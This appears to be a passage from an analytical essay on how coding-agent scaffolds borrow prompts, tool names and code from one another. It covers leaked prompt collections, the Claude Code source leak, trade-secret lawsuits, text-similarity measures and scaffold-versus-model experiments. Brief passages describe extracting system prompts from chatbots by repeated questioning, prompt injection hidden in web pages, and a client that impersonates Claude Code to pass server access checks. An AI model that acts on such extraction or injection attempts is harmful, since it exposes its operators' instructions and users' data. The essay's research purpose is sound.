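| OpenHands | Claude Code | The file format for plugins; the name and arguments of the tool that delegates a task; the division of the prompt into a fixed and a changing part | Comparison of the April and July code |
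| OpenCode | Claude Code | The folder where users keep skills | OpenCode searches Claude Code's own folder |
| Hermes | OpenCode, Codex, OpenClaw, Goose | A way of locating text to edit; automatic approval of commands; a prompt for coordinating agents; hints about context | Comments in the code credit each source |
| Pi | Claude Code | Its identification to the server, the opening of its prompt and the capitalisation of its tool names | Pi's source code |

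The Hermes comments are unusually good evidence because the developers name their sources. Developers can copy prompts, names and file formats unchanged between any two scaffolds, but they can copy code unchanged only if both scaffolds use the same programming language. Hermes is written in Python and its four sources are in TypeScript or Rust, so its developers could paste OpenClaw's prompt but had to rewrite OpenCode's method for locating text.

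OpenHands copied the definition of its delegation tool from Claude Code, but it uses its own code to start a second session and return the result.

Pi's developers copied the opening of Claude Code's prompt for a different reason, which was to gain access to the server. Pi identifies itself as Claude Code so that customers who pay for Claude through a subscription can use that subscription through Pi. The copied text serves this purpose whatever its effect on the agent's work.

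Skills can pass from one product to another without a company copying anything. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. Nine of the eleven agents accept the same basic file format, six look in the same shared folder, and four can download skills from online registries. A skill that a user installs for Claude Code works unmodified in OpenCode, so the same instructions can guide two competing products at once. This is more like Banu's running agent picking up a tool than one release inheriting from another.

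Some features that spread in those months show no signs of copying. For example, the number of model vendors whose agents had a mode for planning without editing rose from two of four to all four. Barbaste and colleagues judge that most of the similarities they saw in April were independent rediscoveries, while those they saw in July are traceable. That judgment is convincing where they can point to a name, a file format or a credit, but less convincing for a general idea such as planning before editing.

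### No shared framework underneath

Competing agents might also be alike because they all use the same library. Agent frameworks such as LangChain and AutoGen give programmers a ready-made control loop, tool handling and memory. If every company built on the same framework, their products would share behaviour even if no company had copied another.

Barbaste and colleagues searched the eleven agents' code, about four million lines, and every list of required libraries for more than a dozen frameworks. None of the agents uses one to run its loop. Gemini CLI uses neither of Google's own two frameworks. The result surprised the researchers, who spent several weeks looking for counterexamples and repeated the search in July. The nearest exceptions are Aider, which can install a framework to answer questions about its own manual, and OpenCode, which relies on an outside library to communicate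 with model providers but runs its own loop.

The finding rules out one common source that could have explained the similarities between agents. It also limits the premise, because every team wrote its own control loop even though free ones were available in the frameworks and in competitors' open repositories. In the cases above, developers who were not forking a product copied names, formats, prompts and specific techniques, but never a whole loop. The complexity hypothesis would predict this, because the loop connects to every other part of the scaffold. But there are too few cases to test the prediction, and the teams may simply have wanted code that was easy to debug.

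They may also have been following the same advice. In December 2024 Anthropic published a guide to building agents that warned about frameworks and recommended starting with direct calls to the model. Barbaste and colleagues leave open whether such guidance influenced other companies or only described what everyone was learning. If it did influence them, a design decision passed between competitors without any copying of text or code.

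Agents share some smaller components, such as the search program ripgrep, which Gemini CLI and OpenCode both include. Developers can also use a competitor's entire scaffold without copying it. Anthropic offers Claude Code's tools and loop as a library, and OpenHands can hand its work to Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI. Products built this way still depend on the supplier. When Anthropic changes the library, any product that installs the new version may behave differently, whereas a copied part stays the same until its new owner edits it.

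### Public prompt collections

Volunteers maintain several large collections of system prompts on GitHub. Galstian (2026), in *The Repo With 142k Stars Collecting Every AI Coding Tool's System Prompt*, describes the most popular one, which includes prompts and tool definitions from more than 25 products. By July 2026, 142,000 users had starred (bookmarked) it and 34,800 had made a personal copy. Galstian writes for Augment Code, whose own tool definitions are in the collection, and suggests that developers adapt Cursor's file-editing rules for their own agents, but gives only a hypothetical example of a developer doing so. The stars are a measure of interest and can't establish whether anyone shipped a product with borrowed text.

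Patsakis and colleagues merged four such collections into 407 files, about 370 of them distinct, from 62 vendors. Only 31 are official publications, all from Anthropic. Users extracted the rest from running products or reconstructed them, and the researchers could not verify that these files are complete or correctly dated.

For five Claude models, a leaked system prompt can be compared with the official one. Four of the leaked files contained between 76% and 94% of the official prompt's five-word sequences, and the fifth contained 38%. The leaked files averaged 20,215 words, compared with 3,080 for the official prompts. Much of the additional text is instructions for using tools, which would interest a competitor more than a published statement of values. The comparison suggests that leaked prompts are often accurate, but it covers only one company.

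*AISPA* (2026), an audit of system prompts, compared copies of the same product's prompt from different collections and found high overlap. This overlap is stronger evidence that the copies are accurate if each collector obtained the prompt separately than if they copied from each other. *AISPA* also notes that products with easily extracted prompts may be over-represented.

A competitor who copies a genuine prompt from another product may be copying an experiment that the product doesn't use. Willison, in *Leaked Windsurf prompt*, found instructions inside the Windsurf code editor that told the model it desperately needed money for its mother's cancer treatment. A Windsurf engineer replied that the text was for research and that no production feature used it.

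Copying a coding agent's prompt may not require a collection. *Arbiter* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, took Claude Code's prompt from the package that users install, Codex's from a text file in its open repository, and Gemini CLI's from the published code that assembles it. OpenCode's developers could have obtained Claude Code's prompt from the installed package too. Most of OpenCode's instruction text matched Claude Code's in June 2025, long before the large source leak of 2026. OpenCode also had a rule similar to the one that makes Claude Code credit Claude as co-author, but its developers removed it that August.

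### The dispute between Windsurf and Cursor

In 2025 the developer Matt Ambrogi posted on X that Windsurf and Cursor, two competing code editors with built-in agents, had nearly identical system prompts. According to AIM Research's *AI Coding Giants Windsurf and Cursor Face Off Over Shared Prompts*, both prompts included the sentence "You are pair programming with a USER to solve their coding task." Ambrogi wrote that the commands for editing files and most details of the code-editing section also matched.

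Kevin Hou, Windsurf's head of product engineering, said that Windsurf had launched with this prompt on 13 November 2024 and that Cursor had used it to speed up work on its agent mode, released on 24 November. AIM Research reports no response from Cursor. Some developers dismissed the controversy, saying that system prompts aren't proprietary, but this doesn't address whether Cursor copied the prompt.

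The matching sentences and tool commands are probably the result of copying, but it is less certain who copied whom. The launch dates show whose prompt reached customers first, but not who wrote it first. Both companies could also have adapted a third text, so Hou's account remains an allegation.

### The Claude Code source leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm, a public registry of software packages. The package included a 59.8-megabyte source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code users run to the code programmers wrote. Bun, which Anthropic used to build the package, generates these files unless developers exclude them, according to Trend Micro. The file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held the full source code of Claude Code. The code filled nearly 2,000 files (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its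 own source code*, 2026) and ran to 512,000 lines (Jenkins, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, 2026).

The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the archive, and within hours people had mirrored it on GitHub. Anthropic said that human error in packaging caused the release and that it exposed no customer data or credentials (Ghaffary and Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic accidentally releases source code for its popular Claude AI agent*). Futurism reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said his team had performed one of several manual release steps incorrectly. Fortune (2026) describes a similar accidental exposure of an early version in February 2025.

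Unlike the prompt collections, this archive also contained the control loop and the permission code. Competitors had a rare chance to read almost all of a commercial scaffold, although the model it was built for remained closed.

Anthropic responded with notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law under which websites remove material at the copyright holder's request. GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories, but that widely repeated number includes repositories without leaked code. In a statement quoted by Analytics Insight, Anthropic explained that the mirror it had named was in the same network of forks as its own public Claude Code repository, so the notice also affected people who had copied only the public repository. PiunikaWeb (2026) mentions a developer whose disabled fork contained no leaked code, just an edit to a skill. Anthropic then withdrew the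 notice for everything except one repository and 96 forks.

Other counts are higher, at 41,500 forks in wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* and 82,000 in Live in the Future. The 97 repositories in Anthropic's reduced notice are the most reliable figure, but this is a minimum because the notice doesn't include mirrors outside that network.

The best-known result of the leak is Claw Code. Sigrid Jin, a student developer, rewrote Claude Code's core features in Python within hours, using OpenAI's Codex for much of the work, and then began a version in Rust. In the README, Jin calls it a "clean-room" rewrite that copies no proprietary source. That term usually means a rewrite from a specification by people who have not seen the original, but Jin describes a single session that began with "reading the original harness structure" and ended with working Python.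 Having read the original might weaken a legal defence, but it makes the inheritance from Claude Code clearer, because the new program's structure depends on the old one's even if no line is the same.

Reports of Claw Code's popularity conflict too. According to its claw-code page, it gained 50,000 stars in two hours. Claw Times noticed three different totals within a week, and Barbaste and colleagues give about 100,000 stars after some days. Each star count could have been correct when it was taken. Futurism reports almost 100,000 forks, but it may have mistaken stars for forks. None of these figures shows how many people use Claw Code or whether any other product has taken code from it.

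The leak also had less visible effect on established competitors than its publicity might suggest, and Claw Code remains its only well-documented descendant. Codex and OpenHands took parts from Claude Code in the months after the leak, but Barbaste and colleagues don't connect those borrowings to it. The hook event names and the plugin format weren't secret, because anyone who writes a hook or a plugin for Claude Code has to know them. Ordinary users would be less likely to notice the way OpenHands divides its prompt, but nothing ties that to the leaked files either.

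### Licences, copyright and trade secrets

An open licence lets others legally fork a product, but the owner can release future versions without one. In May 2026 Google announced that it would replace Gemini CLI with Antigravity CLI, which is closed-source. Alibaba can keep what it took from Gemini CLI, but it cannot fork Antigravity CLI. The popular prompt collection also has an open licence, the GPL, although its maintainer can hardly grant rights to text that belongs to other companies.

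Copyright protects the form of a text or program, not the ideas in it. Anthropic could use it to remove exact copies, but Claw Code was still on GitHub in July. Rewriting a large program used to take enough work to protect it in practice. Jin's overnight version suggests that coding agents have reduced that work, at least for the main features. wshoffner.dev also questions whether Anthropic owns the copyright if an AI system wrote much of the code, which the takedown notices did not settle.

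Trade-secret law can also protect ideas and information if the owner keeps them secret. The main attempt to apply it to a system prompt was *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI system that answers doctors' medical questions, sued Pathway, a Canadian competitor, in a Massachusetts federal court in February 2025. In its complaint, OpenEvidence accused Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie of repeatedly trying to make its system reveal its prompt. Bloomberg Law also reported an allegation that Pathway had gained access with a medical practitioner's credentials.

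Pathway told Law360 that the case was "without precedent, without merit" and an attempt to slow its growth. In June it asked the court to dismiss the suit as speculation, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al*. The medical network Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence withdrew the case in October 2025 without a ruling on the central question. The withdrawal was without prejudice, so OpenEvidence may sue again, and it planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025).

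The related cases have not produced an answer either. OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claims against Doximity, but the judge allowed other claims to proceed, including computer fraud and breach of contract, Bloomberg Law reported. OpenEvidence settled with a third competitor, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). No court in these cases decided whether questioning a chatbot until it reveals its prompt is a proper means of obtaining it, an issue identified in Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). This matters because the law does not protect information that others can readily obtain by proper means. A prompt that ships inside a package anyone can download would presumably be even harder to defend as a secret.

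The Pathway case is weak evidence of copying. OpenEvidence described attempts to obtain its prompt, but no court found that Pathway obtained or used any of it.

Prompts, tools and code may also pass between products when employees change jobs. xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarises her reasoning that asking new employees about their past work is not the same as encouraging theft. An engineer may remember how a former employer's scaffold handles a problem and write something similar, leaving no matching text for outsiders to find.

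## Telling copied text from independent convergence

Codex's hook names and the credits in Hermes's code prove that developers copy from competitors. They don't show how much of the general similarity between scaffolds comes from copying, or how long the copies last, which is what the second premise is about.

Shared wording is the most practical evidence of copying, because two people rarely write the same long sentence by chance. In 2026, Patsakis and colleagues measured shared wording among leaked and published prompts from many companies, and Paixão and colleagues did the same for requests they had recorded from five coding agents.

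### Measuring shared wording

A word 5-gram is a run of five consecutive words. To compare two texts, a program lists every 5-gram in each and counts those that occur in both. A run of five words is much less likely to match by accident than a single word such as "the" or "file", which nearly every coding prompt contains.

Take two invented instructions:

- A: Always ask the user before you delete any file.
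- B: Ask the user before you delete any branch or push to a remote.

Ignoring capitals, A has nine words and therefore five 5-grams, from "always ask the user before" to "before you delete any file". B has thirteen words and nine 5-grams. Three occur in both: "ask the user before you", "the user before you delete" and "user before you delete any".

Jaccard similarity is the number of shared 5-grams divided by the number of different 5-grams in the two texts together. A and B together have 5 + 9 − 3 = 11, so

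J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 3/11 ≈ 0.27

Containment divides the shared 5-grams by the total for one text alone, so it has a direction:

C(A in B) = |A ∩ B| / |A| = 3/5 = 60%

C(B in A) = |A ∩ B| / |B| = 3/9 ≈ 33%

Containment is more informative than Jaccard similarity when the texts differ in length. Suppose a company pastes a rival's 500-word prompt into its own, bringing the total to 5,000 words. The Jaccard similarity is only about 10%, but the containment of the rival's prompt is 100% because all of it appears in the company's prompt.

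Both measures fall quickly when someone edits the text. Changing "delete" to "remove" in A breaks three of its five 5-grams. Rewriting it as "Get permission before removing anything" leaves none intact, although an agent might well behave the same way. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two texts are unconnected. A high score is good evidence that they are connected, but it doesn't show who copied whom, or whether both teams used a third text.

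### Products that share text

Patsakis and colleagues applied these measures to 95 of their 407 prompts, taking the longest file for each combination of vendor and product type. Substantial overlap between vendors was rare. The ninth-closest pair in their list had a Jaccard similarity of 0.05.

Roo Code and Cline are the closest pair, with 54% of Roo Code's 5-grams also occurring in Cline's prompt. Roo Code is an acknowledged fork of Cline, so this figure is a useful benchmark for how much wording two products can still share when the developers of one started with the other's whole prompt.

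Tencent's CodeBuddy comes close to that. Half of the 5-grams in its Craft mode prompt also occur in Cline's prompt, and both prompts introduce the assistant with the same sentence except for the name. Independent writing can't plausibly explain this. CodeBuddy shares less with Roo Code (31%), which suggests that its text came from Cline itself or from a version of Roo Code that had changed little from Cline.

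The system prompts of Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser and Perplexity's browser assistant have a containment of 40%, meaning that they have two-fifths of their five-word sequences in common. Both deal with prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or an email. They rank sources of instructions in the same order and list typical attacks. Patsakis and colleagues call the pair a close paraphrase and leave open whether one team influenced the other or both followed a common convention. Copying, in one direction or from a shared source, is the better explanation, because a convention could account for the order of topics but would hardly produce so much identical wording.

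Cursor and Windsurf, whose prompts Ambrogi called nearly identical in 2025, are not among the nine closest pairs. Their developers may have rewritten the prompts since then, or the longest file for each product may not be the one he compared.

These results depend on the quality of the leaked texts, and 341 of the 407 files had no near-duplicate in another collection to check against. Patsakis and colleagues also compared successive versions of Claude's prompts. Anthropic added and removed an average total of 1,300 to 1,400 words between consecutive official versions. In a series of leaked versions, the average was about 15,000. Leaked files tend to be several times longer, which explains part of the gap, but the researchers still see the gap as a reason not to treat a series of leaks as a product's real history.

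Missing or garbled passages normally lower the overlap between two prompts, so they are more likely to hide copying than to falsely suggest it. Mislabelled files are a more serious problem because they can make two products appear to share text that only one of them uses. The same error can occur when a user asks a model for its instructions and it recites a famous prompt from its training data.

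### Likeness of meaning and structure

Patsakis and colleagues compared meaning using MiniLM, a small model that turns a passage into a list of numbers so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. A score near 1 means the two lists point in almost the same direction. Several pairs of coding agents scored very high while sharing almost no text.

| Pair | Similarity of meaning | Jaccard similarity of wording |
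|---|---|---|
| Devin and Amp | 0.915 | 0.014 |
| Devin and GitHub Copilot CLI | 0.893 | 0.001 |
| Augment Code and Devin | 0.881 | 0.001 |
| Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI | 0.871 | 0.002 |
| Anthropic's and Perplexity's browser assistants | 0.864 | 0.20 |

Across all pairs, the two measures had a correlation of only 0.175.

The high scores for meaning don't prove that anyone paraphrased a competitor, because these products do the same job and any prompt for a coding agent has to cover reading files, running commands and reporting results. The method also averages the numbers for all the passages in a prompt, so the score mostly reflects the general subject, not individual rules. Two prompts with opposite rules about deleting files could still score high.

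Similar structure is no better as proof of copying. The researchers removed the ordinary language from the prompts and compared the remaining headings, lists, code blocks and tags. One of the closest matches was between a planning mode in Kiro, a code editor from Amazon Web Services, and Microsoft's Copilot for Word. They scored 0.73 on structure but had no wording in common, and neither team had an obvious reason to copy the other's layout. Shuffling the elements of each prompt hardly changed the average overlap between vendors, so the similarity comes mostly from the kinds of formatting used rather than their order. The exception is the browser assistants from Anthropic and Perplexity, which are the closest pair from different vendors in structure and also share much of their wording and meaning.

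A match between two prompts is stronger evidence of copying when there was no practical reason for it. Programmers working independently will tell an agent to read a file before editing it, but they have no reason to all capitalize the last word of "pair programming with a USER".

### How long copied wording lasts

Paixão and colleagues avoided the uncertainty about leaks by recording requests straight from the running programs. They divided each agent's instruction text into segments of roughly one sentence and compared the latest releases at the end of every month. A segment counted as shared only if another agent sent exactly the same text, and they ignored segments shorter than 30 characters. This test is stricter than comparing 5-grams, and the invented instructions A and B would not count as a match at all.

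Six of the ten pairs of agents never shared a segment, but the overlap in the other four was sometimes large. In June 2025, 87% of OpenCode's segments matched Claude Code's. Between September and December, up to 90% matched Codex's instead. In April 2026, text from Claude Code on memory and to-do lists made up 31% of the segments in Qwen Code, which had begun as a fork of Gemini CLI.

Almost all of this overlap then disappeared. By August 2026, at least 95% of each agent's segments appeared in none of the other four. Qwen Code, a fork of Gemini CLI, therefore shared almost no segments with its parent thirteen months after the fork's first stable release.

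The 95% figure may make copied text look rarer than it is. The comparison uses the current release of each agent, so a sentence that OpenCode took from Claude Code and kept would count as unique once Anthropic deleted the original. Paixão and colleagues attribute the decline partly to changes in the source agents. A sentence with one altered word also counts as unique. The segments exclude tool definitions, which make up most of the request in Claude Code, Qwen Code and OpenCode, so the comparison would miss a copied tool description.

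OpenCode's switch from one competitor's wording to another's may also have come from a change in which prompt it sends to GPT-5, a simpler explanation than rewriting. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode has nine base prompts for different families of models, and the recordings used GPT-5 throughout. Its developers may have started sending a Codex-like prompt to OpenAI's models while keeping the older text for others. The Claude Code wording could then have lasted longer in OpenCode than the recordings suggest.

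Even so, developers replace instruction text at a high rate. Over the whole period, the five teams added 306,176 characters of segments and removed 263,685, or 86 for every 100 added. They usually added or removed whole segments (3,108 additions and 2,751 removals) and modified only 537.

Only 29% of updates, though, altered a segment or a tool, not counting changes to dates and version numbers. The median change in those updates was 0.6% to 2% of the request, depending on the agent. In each agent, 5 to 10 large updates account for half of all the editing. An instruction is therefore very likely to pass unchanged from one release to the next until a major revision removes it along with much of the text around it.

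Whether copied wording "lasts" therefore depends on whether time is measured in releases or months. OpenCode published 930 eligible releases in about fourteen months, or roughly two a day. At that pace, text that stayed from September to December would have passed through some 250 releases, which is a long time if each release is a generation but only one autumn for a user. Premise 2 is about likeness between competing products over time, so months matter more than releases, and by that standard most of the copied wording was short-lived.

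Some rules last much longer than others. Claude Code has kept its instruction to credit Claude as co-author for about eighteen months, but has changed its policy on code comments five times. The strictest version forbade comments unless the user asked for them. A later version requires the model to match the density of comments already in the file. A competitor that copied the strict rule in 2025 and kept it would now differ from Claude Code as a result of copying.

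### Was subagent delegation inherited?

The agents have become more alike in some ways even as their wording has diverged. All five can now pass part of a task to a second model session, called a subagent. They also send the model a catalogue of capabilities it can use, such as skills and subagents. These catalogues appeared in Codex and Gemini CLI in December 2025 and in Qwen Code in June 2026. Claude Code had subagents in its first recorded release, which suggests but does not prove that the others inherited the idea from it.

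The order of the dates only weakly supports this. Researchers had already published systems such as MetaGPT, which divides software work among agents with roles such as architect and engineer. Barbaste and colleagues also point to an article in which Anthropic explained how it built a multi-agent research system. The teams could have drawn on any of these sources. They were evidently not just following the article's advice, though, because it cautioned that most coding work offers fewer opportunities for parallel agents than research does, yet seven of the eleven coding agents in Barbaste and colleagues' study have one agent coordinating others.

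Differences in how teams built delegation give more reason to doubt direct copying. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of thirteen open-source coding agents and found explicit delegation in five, each with a different mechanism. Codex gives the model separate tools for starting a subagent, sending it input, resuming it, waiting for it and closing it. OpenCode has a single task tool that starts a specialist, such as an explorer that by default cannot edit files. Gemini CLI runs the subagent in its own loop with a deadline, and gives it one last turn to produce a result when time runs out. Teams that had copied a competitor's design would probably have built more similar mechanisms.

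Rombaut finds that agents are most alike where something outside the scaffold limits the choices. Every agent that lets the model act on its own can read, search, edit and run code, because programming requires all four. Agents are also moving towards editing code by replacing an exact string of text, since models make fewer mistakes that way than with line numbers. Rombaut leaves open whether teams discovered this independently or imitated each other. Designs differ where no best solution has emerged, as with the seven ways of handling a conversation that grows too long.

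Delegation lets an agent work on several files at once and give each session its own permissions, which is useful enough for separate teams to want it. But a team could also have seen its value while using a competitor's product and then built its own version. In either case, the products would share an ability but have different text and code, so the evidence can't distinguish independent invention from this kind of imitation.

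OpenHands had its own way to delegate before it copied the interface of Claude Code's delegation tool. The version that Rombaut examined already had a working method, built on OpenHands's record of events. Its developers later gave their delegation tool the same name and arguments as Claude Code's.

### Copying and reconstruction

Writers on memes, the supposed units of culture that spread by imitation, distinguish copying a product from copying the instructions for making it. A carpenter can copy a chair by studying the finished product and building one like it, or by working from the original plans. Blackmore (2007), in *Those dreaded memes*, suggests that modern memes have begun to divide into replicators and vehicles, much as biologists separate genes from the bodies they help to build.

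A developer can copy a competitor's agent by pasting its prompt or by imitating the behaviour that the prompt's instructions produce. Pasting copies everything in the prompt, including rules that never have any visible effect, while imitation can copy only what the developer saw the agent do. Comparing the text of two prompts is a good way to detect pasting but almost useless for detecting imitation.

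The anthropologist Dan Sperber objects more generally to treating culture as copying, because people often rebuild an idea from incomplete evidence and their own knowledge. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) illustrates this with a child learning the word "dog". The child can imitate the sound but can't observe the meaning, so she has to work out for herself that the word covers all dogs and no cats. Similarly, OpenAI's programmers could copy the names of Codex's hooks, but they had to build the behaviour behind them.

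Reconstruction can also make things more alike than copying would. Claidière and colleagues describe a student who corrects a lecturer's spelling mistake without thinking while taking notes. Strict copying would have preserved the mistake. Students share a knowledge of spelling, so their notes tend towards the same correct form whatever the lecturer wrote. The paper calls such a form an attractor. For coding agents, attractors could include editing formats that models handle reliably and working habits that programmers already share. If teams keep revising borrowed instructions towards the same practical solutions, their agents will stay similar even after the borrowed wording is gone.

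Selection and attraction can both make a trait more common. Selection appears in the first term of the Price equation, when some variants leave more copies than others. Attraction appears in the second term. If every developer who borrows a rule changes it in the same direction, the average shifts even if all variants leave equally many copies. Growing similarity between agents therefore isn't enough to show that selection has favoured anything.

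Even a causal link between two very similar items doesn't show that one inherited anything from the other, as Sperber argues in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000). Claidière and colleagues give the example of contagious laughter, where one person's laugh sets off another's, but the second person already knew how to laugh. News that a competitor has subagents might similarly prompt a team to build its own when it already knows how.

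*Replicate after reading* answers Sperber by distinguishing between evoking cultural information and extracting it, and argues that replication is a useful idea if it means the transfer of information in any material form. On this view, a paraphrase can count as replication. For example, a developer extracts a rule from a competitor's prompt when they read that the agent must run the tests before reporting success and then write that rule in new words. They extract very little if they see the word "subagents" in an advertisement and design everything else themselves.

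*If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) examines the dispute between researchers who see cultural transmission as mainly preserving variants and those who think people recreate them each time. According to Scott-Phillips, both camps accept that people reconstruct what they learn, but they disagree about how much this matters for explaining culture. In scaffolds, the importance of reconstruction seems to vary by part. Developers can keep a file format or a list of names exactly, and have a reason to do so when users' own files depend on it, but they have no such reason to keep a sentence of guidance once they think of a better one.

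Under Godfrey-Smith's test, applied to one feature at a time, a feature is inherited if it would have been different had the same feature of the source been different. This is broader than requiring unchanged wording, which would end OpenCode's inheritance from Claude Code as soon as somebody rephrased the borrowed rules, and narrower than counting every ability that a competitor had first, which would include independent inventions. Most of the wording of OpenCode's June 2025 prompt passes the test, as do the name and arguments of OpenHands's delegation tool. A paraphrased rule can pass too, though proving it would take a credit in the code, a developer's account or some arbitrary detail that survived the rewriting.

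Subagent delegation as a general ability has not passed this test, since nobody has shown that Codex or Gemini CLI would lack it if Claude Code had never had it. The second premise therefore holds for particular pairs of products over months, and for some names and formats. Copying is one possible explanation for the broad similarity among coding agents in 2026, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is the main one.

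## How much of an agent's behaviour comes from its scaffold

A copied prompt can pass on behaviour only if prompts affect behaviour. Premise 3 is that scaffolds account for much of the difference in behaviour between agent systems. Comparing finished products such as Claude Code and Codex can't test this, because they differ in both model and scaffold. The right experiment is to run each of several models in each of several scaffolds on the same tasks.

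### Separating the model from the scaffold

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, divide the score of model m in scaffold h on run σ into five parts:

y_mhσ = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε_mhσ

Here μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect α_m is the model's average score minus μ, and the scaffold effect β_h is the scaffold's average score minus μ. The interaction effect γ_mh is the average score of a model-scaffold pair minus the sum of μ, α_m and β_h. The term ε_mhσ is a single run's score minus the pair's average, and it varies because an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

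Take two models and two scaffolds, and ignore the variation between runs.

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| Average | 45 | 75 | 60 |

The model averages lie 10 points either side of the overall average of 60. Squaring that difference and counting it once for each of the four scores gives the model effect's contribution to the total variation, 4 × 10² = 400. The scaffold averages lie 15 points from 60 and contribute 4 × 15² = 900. If the two effects simply added up, model A would score 60 − 10 − 15 = 35 in scaffold 1. It scores 40, and the other three scores also differ from their predicted values by 5, so the interaction contributes 4 × 5² = 100. Out of a total of 1,400, the model accounts for 29%, the scaffold for 64% and the interaction for 7%.

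If a weaker model that scores 10 and 30 replaces model A, moving to scaffold 2 still adds 20 points to the first model's score and 40 to the second's, so the scaffold and the interaction still contribute 900 and 100. But the model averages are now 50 points apart, so the model effect contributes 4 × 25² = 2,500. The scaffold's share falls to 26% only because the comparison includes a different model.

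The scaffold's share also depends on whether researchers count the interaction between model and scaffold towards it. Wang and colleagues do, which would give the scaffold 71% in the first example, but the interaction could also be counted towards the model. In their own experiment, Wang and colleagues ran five models in five scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The scaffold and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores.

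Models and scaffolds explain even less of the variance when the analysis covers single tasks instead of average scores, because some tasks are much harder than others. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), task difficulty explains about 33% of the variance and differences between benchmarks explain 26%.

### Two experiments with opposite results

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Their main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent solves a problem if its changes pass the project's tests. By the calculation above, the model accounts for about 96% of the variation in scores on the 45 hardest tasks, the scaffold for less than 1%, and chance and the interaction between model and scaffold for 4%. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved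 36 to 38 of these tasks depending on the scaffold, and the weakest, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 10 to 15.

*Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested each of six scaffolds with each of three small models on 100 tasks from the same benchmark. The same calculation on its results gives 56% for the scaffold, 10% for the model, and 34% for interaction and chance.

The choice of models explains part of the contrast. Liu and Han's models differ greatly in ability, while Zhao and colleagues chose three that could each run on a single graphics processor. Removing Claude Opus 5.5 alone from Liu and Han's results lowers the share attributed to the choice of model from 96% to 86%.

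The scaffolds also differ more in the second experiment. One, Agentless, takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps and doesn't let it run commands. Another, AutoCodeRover, also controls the order of the work, and the researchers left out a testing stage in both. These two solved 17 to 39 tasks, depending on the model, while OpenCode and OpenHands solved 42 to 63. Few companies would now sell an agent built like Agentless, so the 56% probably overstates the differences among current products.

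Both experiments include OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. In Zhao and colleagues' results, OpenCode solved 61 tasks and mini-SWE-agent 57 with the model Qwen3-Coder-Next, and 51 and 49 with GLM-4.7-Flash. These small gaps are consistent with Liu and Han's findings. With Devstral-Small, however, OpenCode solved 44 and mini-SWE-agent only 22. Mistral developed Devstral-Small with the makers of OpenHands, and the model solved the most tasks, 54, with that scaffold.

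Liu and Han also measured how much results change by chance. When they reran the same model in the same scaffold, the outcome changed on 13% of the 45 hard tasks in the median comparison. Changing the scaffold also changed the outcome on 13% of tasks, and changing the model changed it on 26%. Many earlier claims about scaffolds rest on a single run of each model and scaffold pair, and with 45 tasks a real gap of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. Chance could explain many of the gains that companies advertise, though not gaps of 30 or 40 points like those in Zhao and colleagues' results.

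Two differences in Liu and Han's results look real, one against OpenCode and one in its favour. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on a larger set of 445 tasks, probably because it does not ask the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. This ended 34 of its attempts, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, but by less than 2 on the larger set.

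Other studies have found similar interactions. In a small test in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points, and one scaffold tripled the gap between two of Anthropic's models. *CoEvoBench* (2026) describes a case where further training improved an agent's results under one scaffold but worsened them once the scaffold had changed.

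### Changing the scaffold under a fixed model

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested what a scaffold can do when that window is nearly full. Both versions of the scaffold used the same model, tasks and tools. The control version sent the model the entire conversation at every step and stopped when it no longer fitted. The treatment version shortened older tool results as the window filled, told the model to change its approach when it kept repeating a failing command, and prevented a few predictable mistakes with commands.

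With a window of 20,480 tokens, the control solved 43 of 169 tasks and the treatment solved 72. With 43,008 tokens, the figures were 76 and 87. With 262,144 tokens, they were 102 and 101. The treatment's advantage on these tasks disappeared at this largest size, where the window almost never filled. But on another benchmark, agents still repaired somewhat more of the required behaviour under the treatment.

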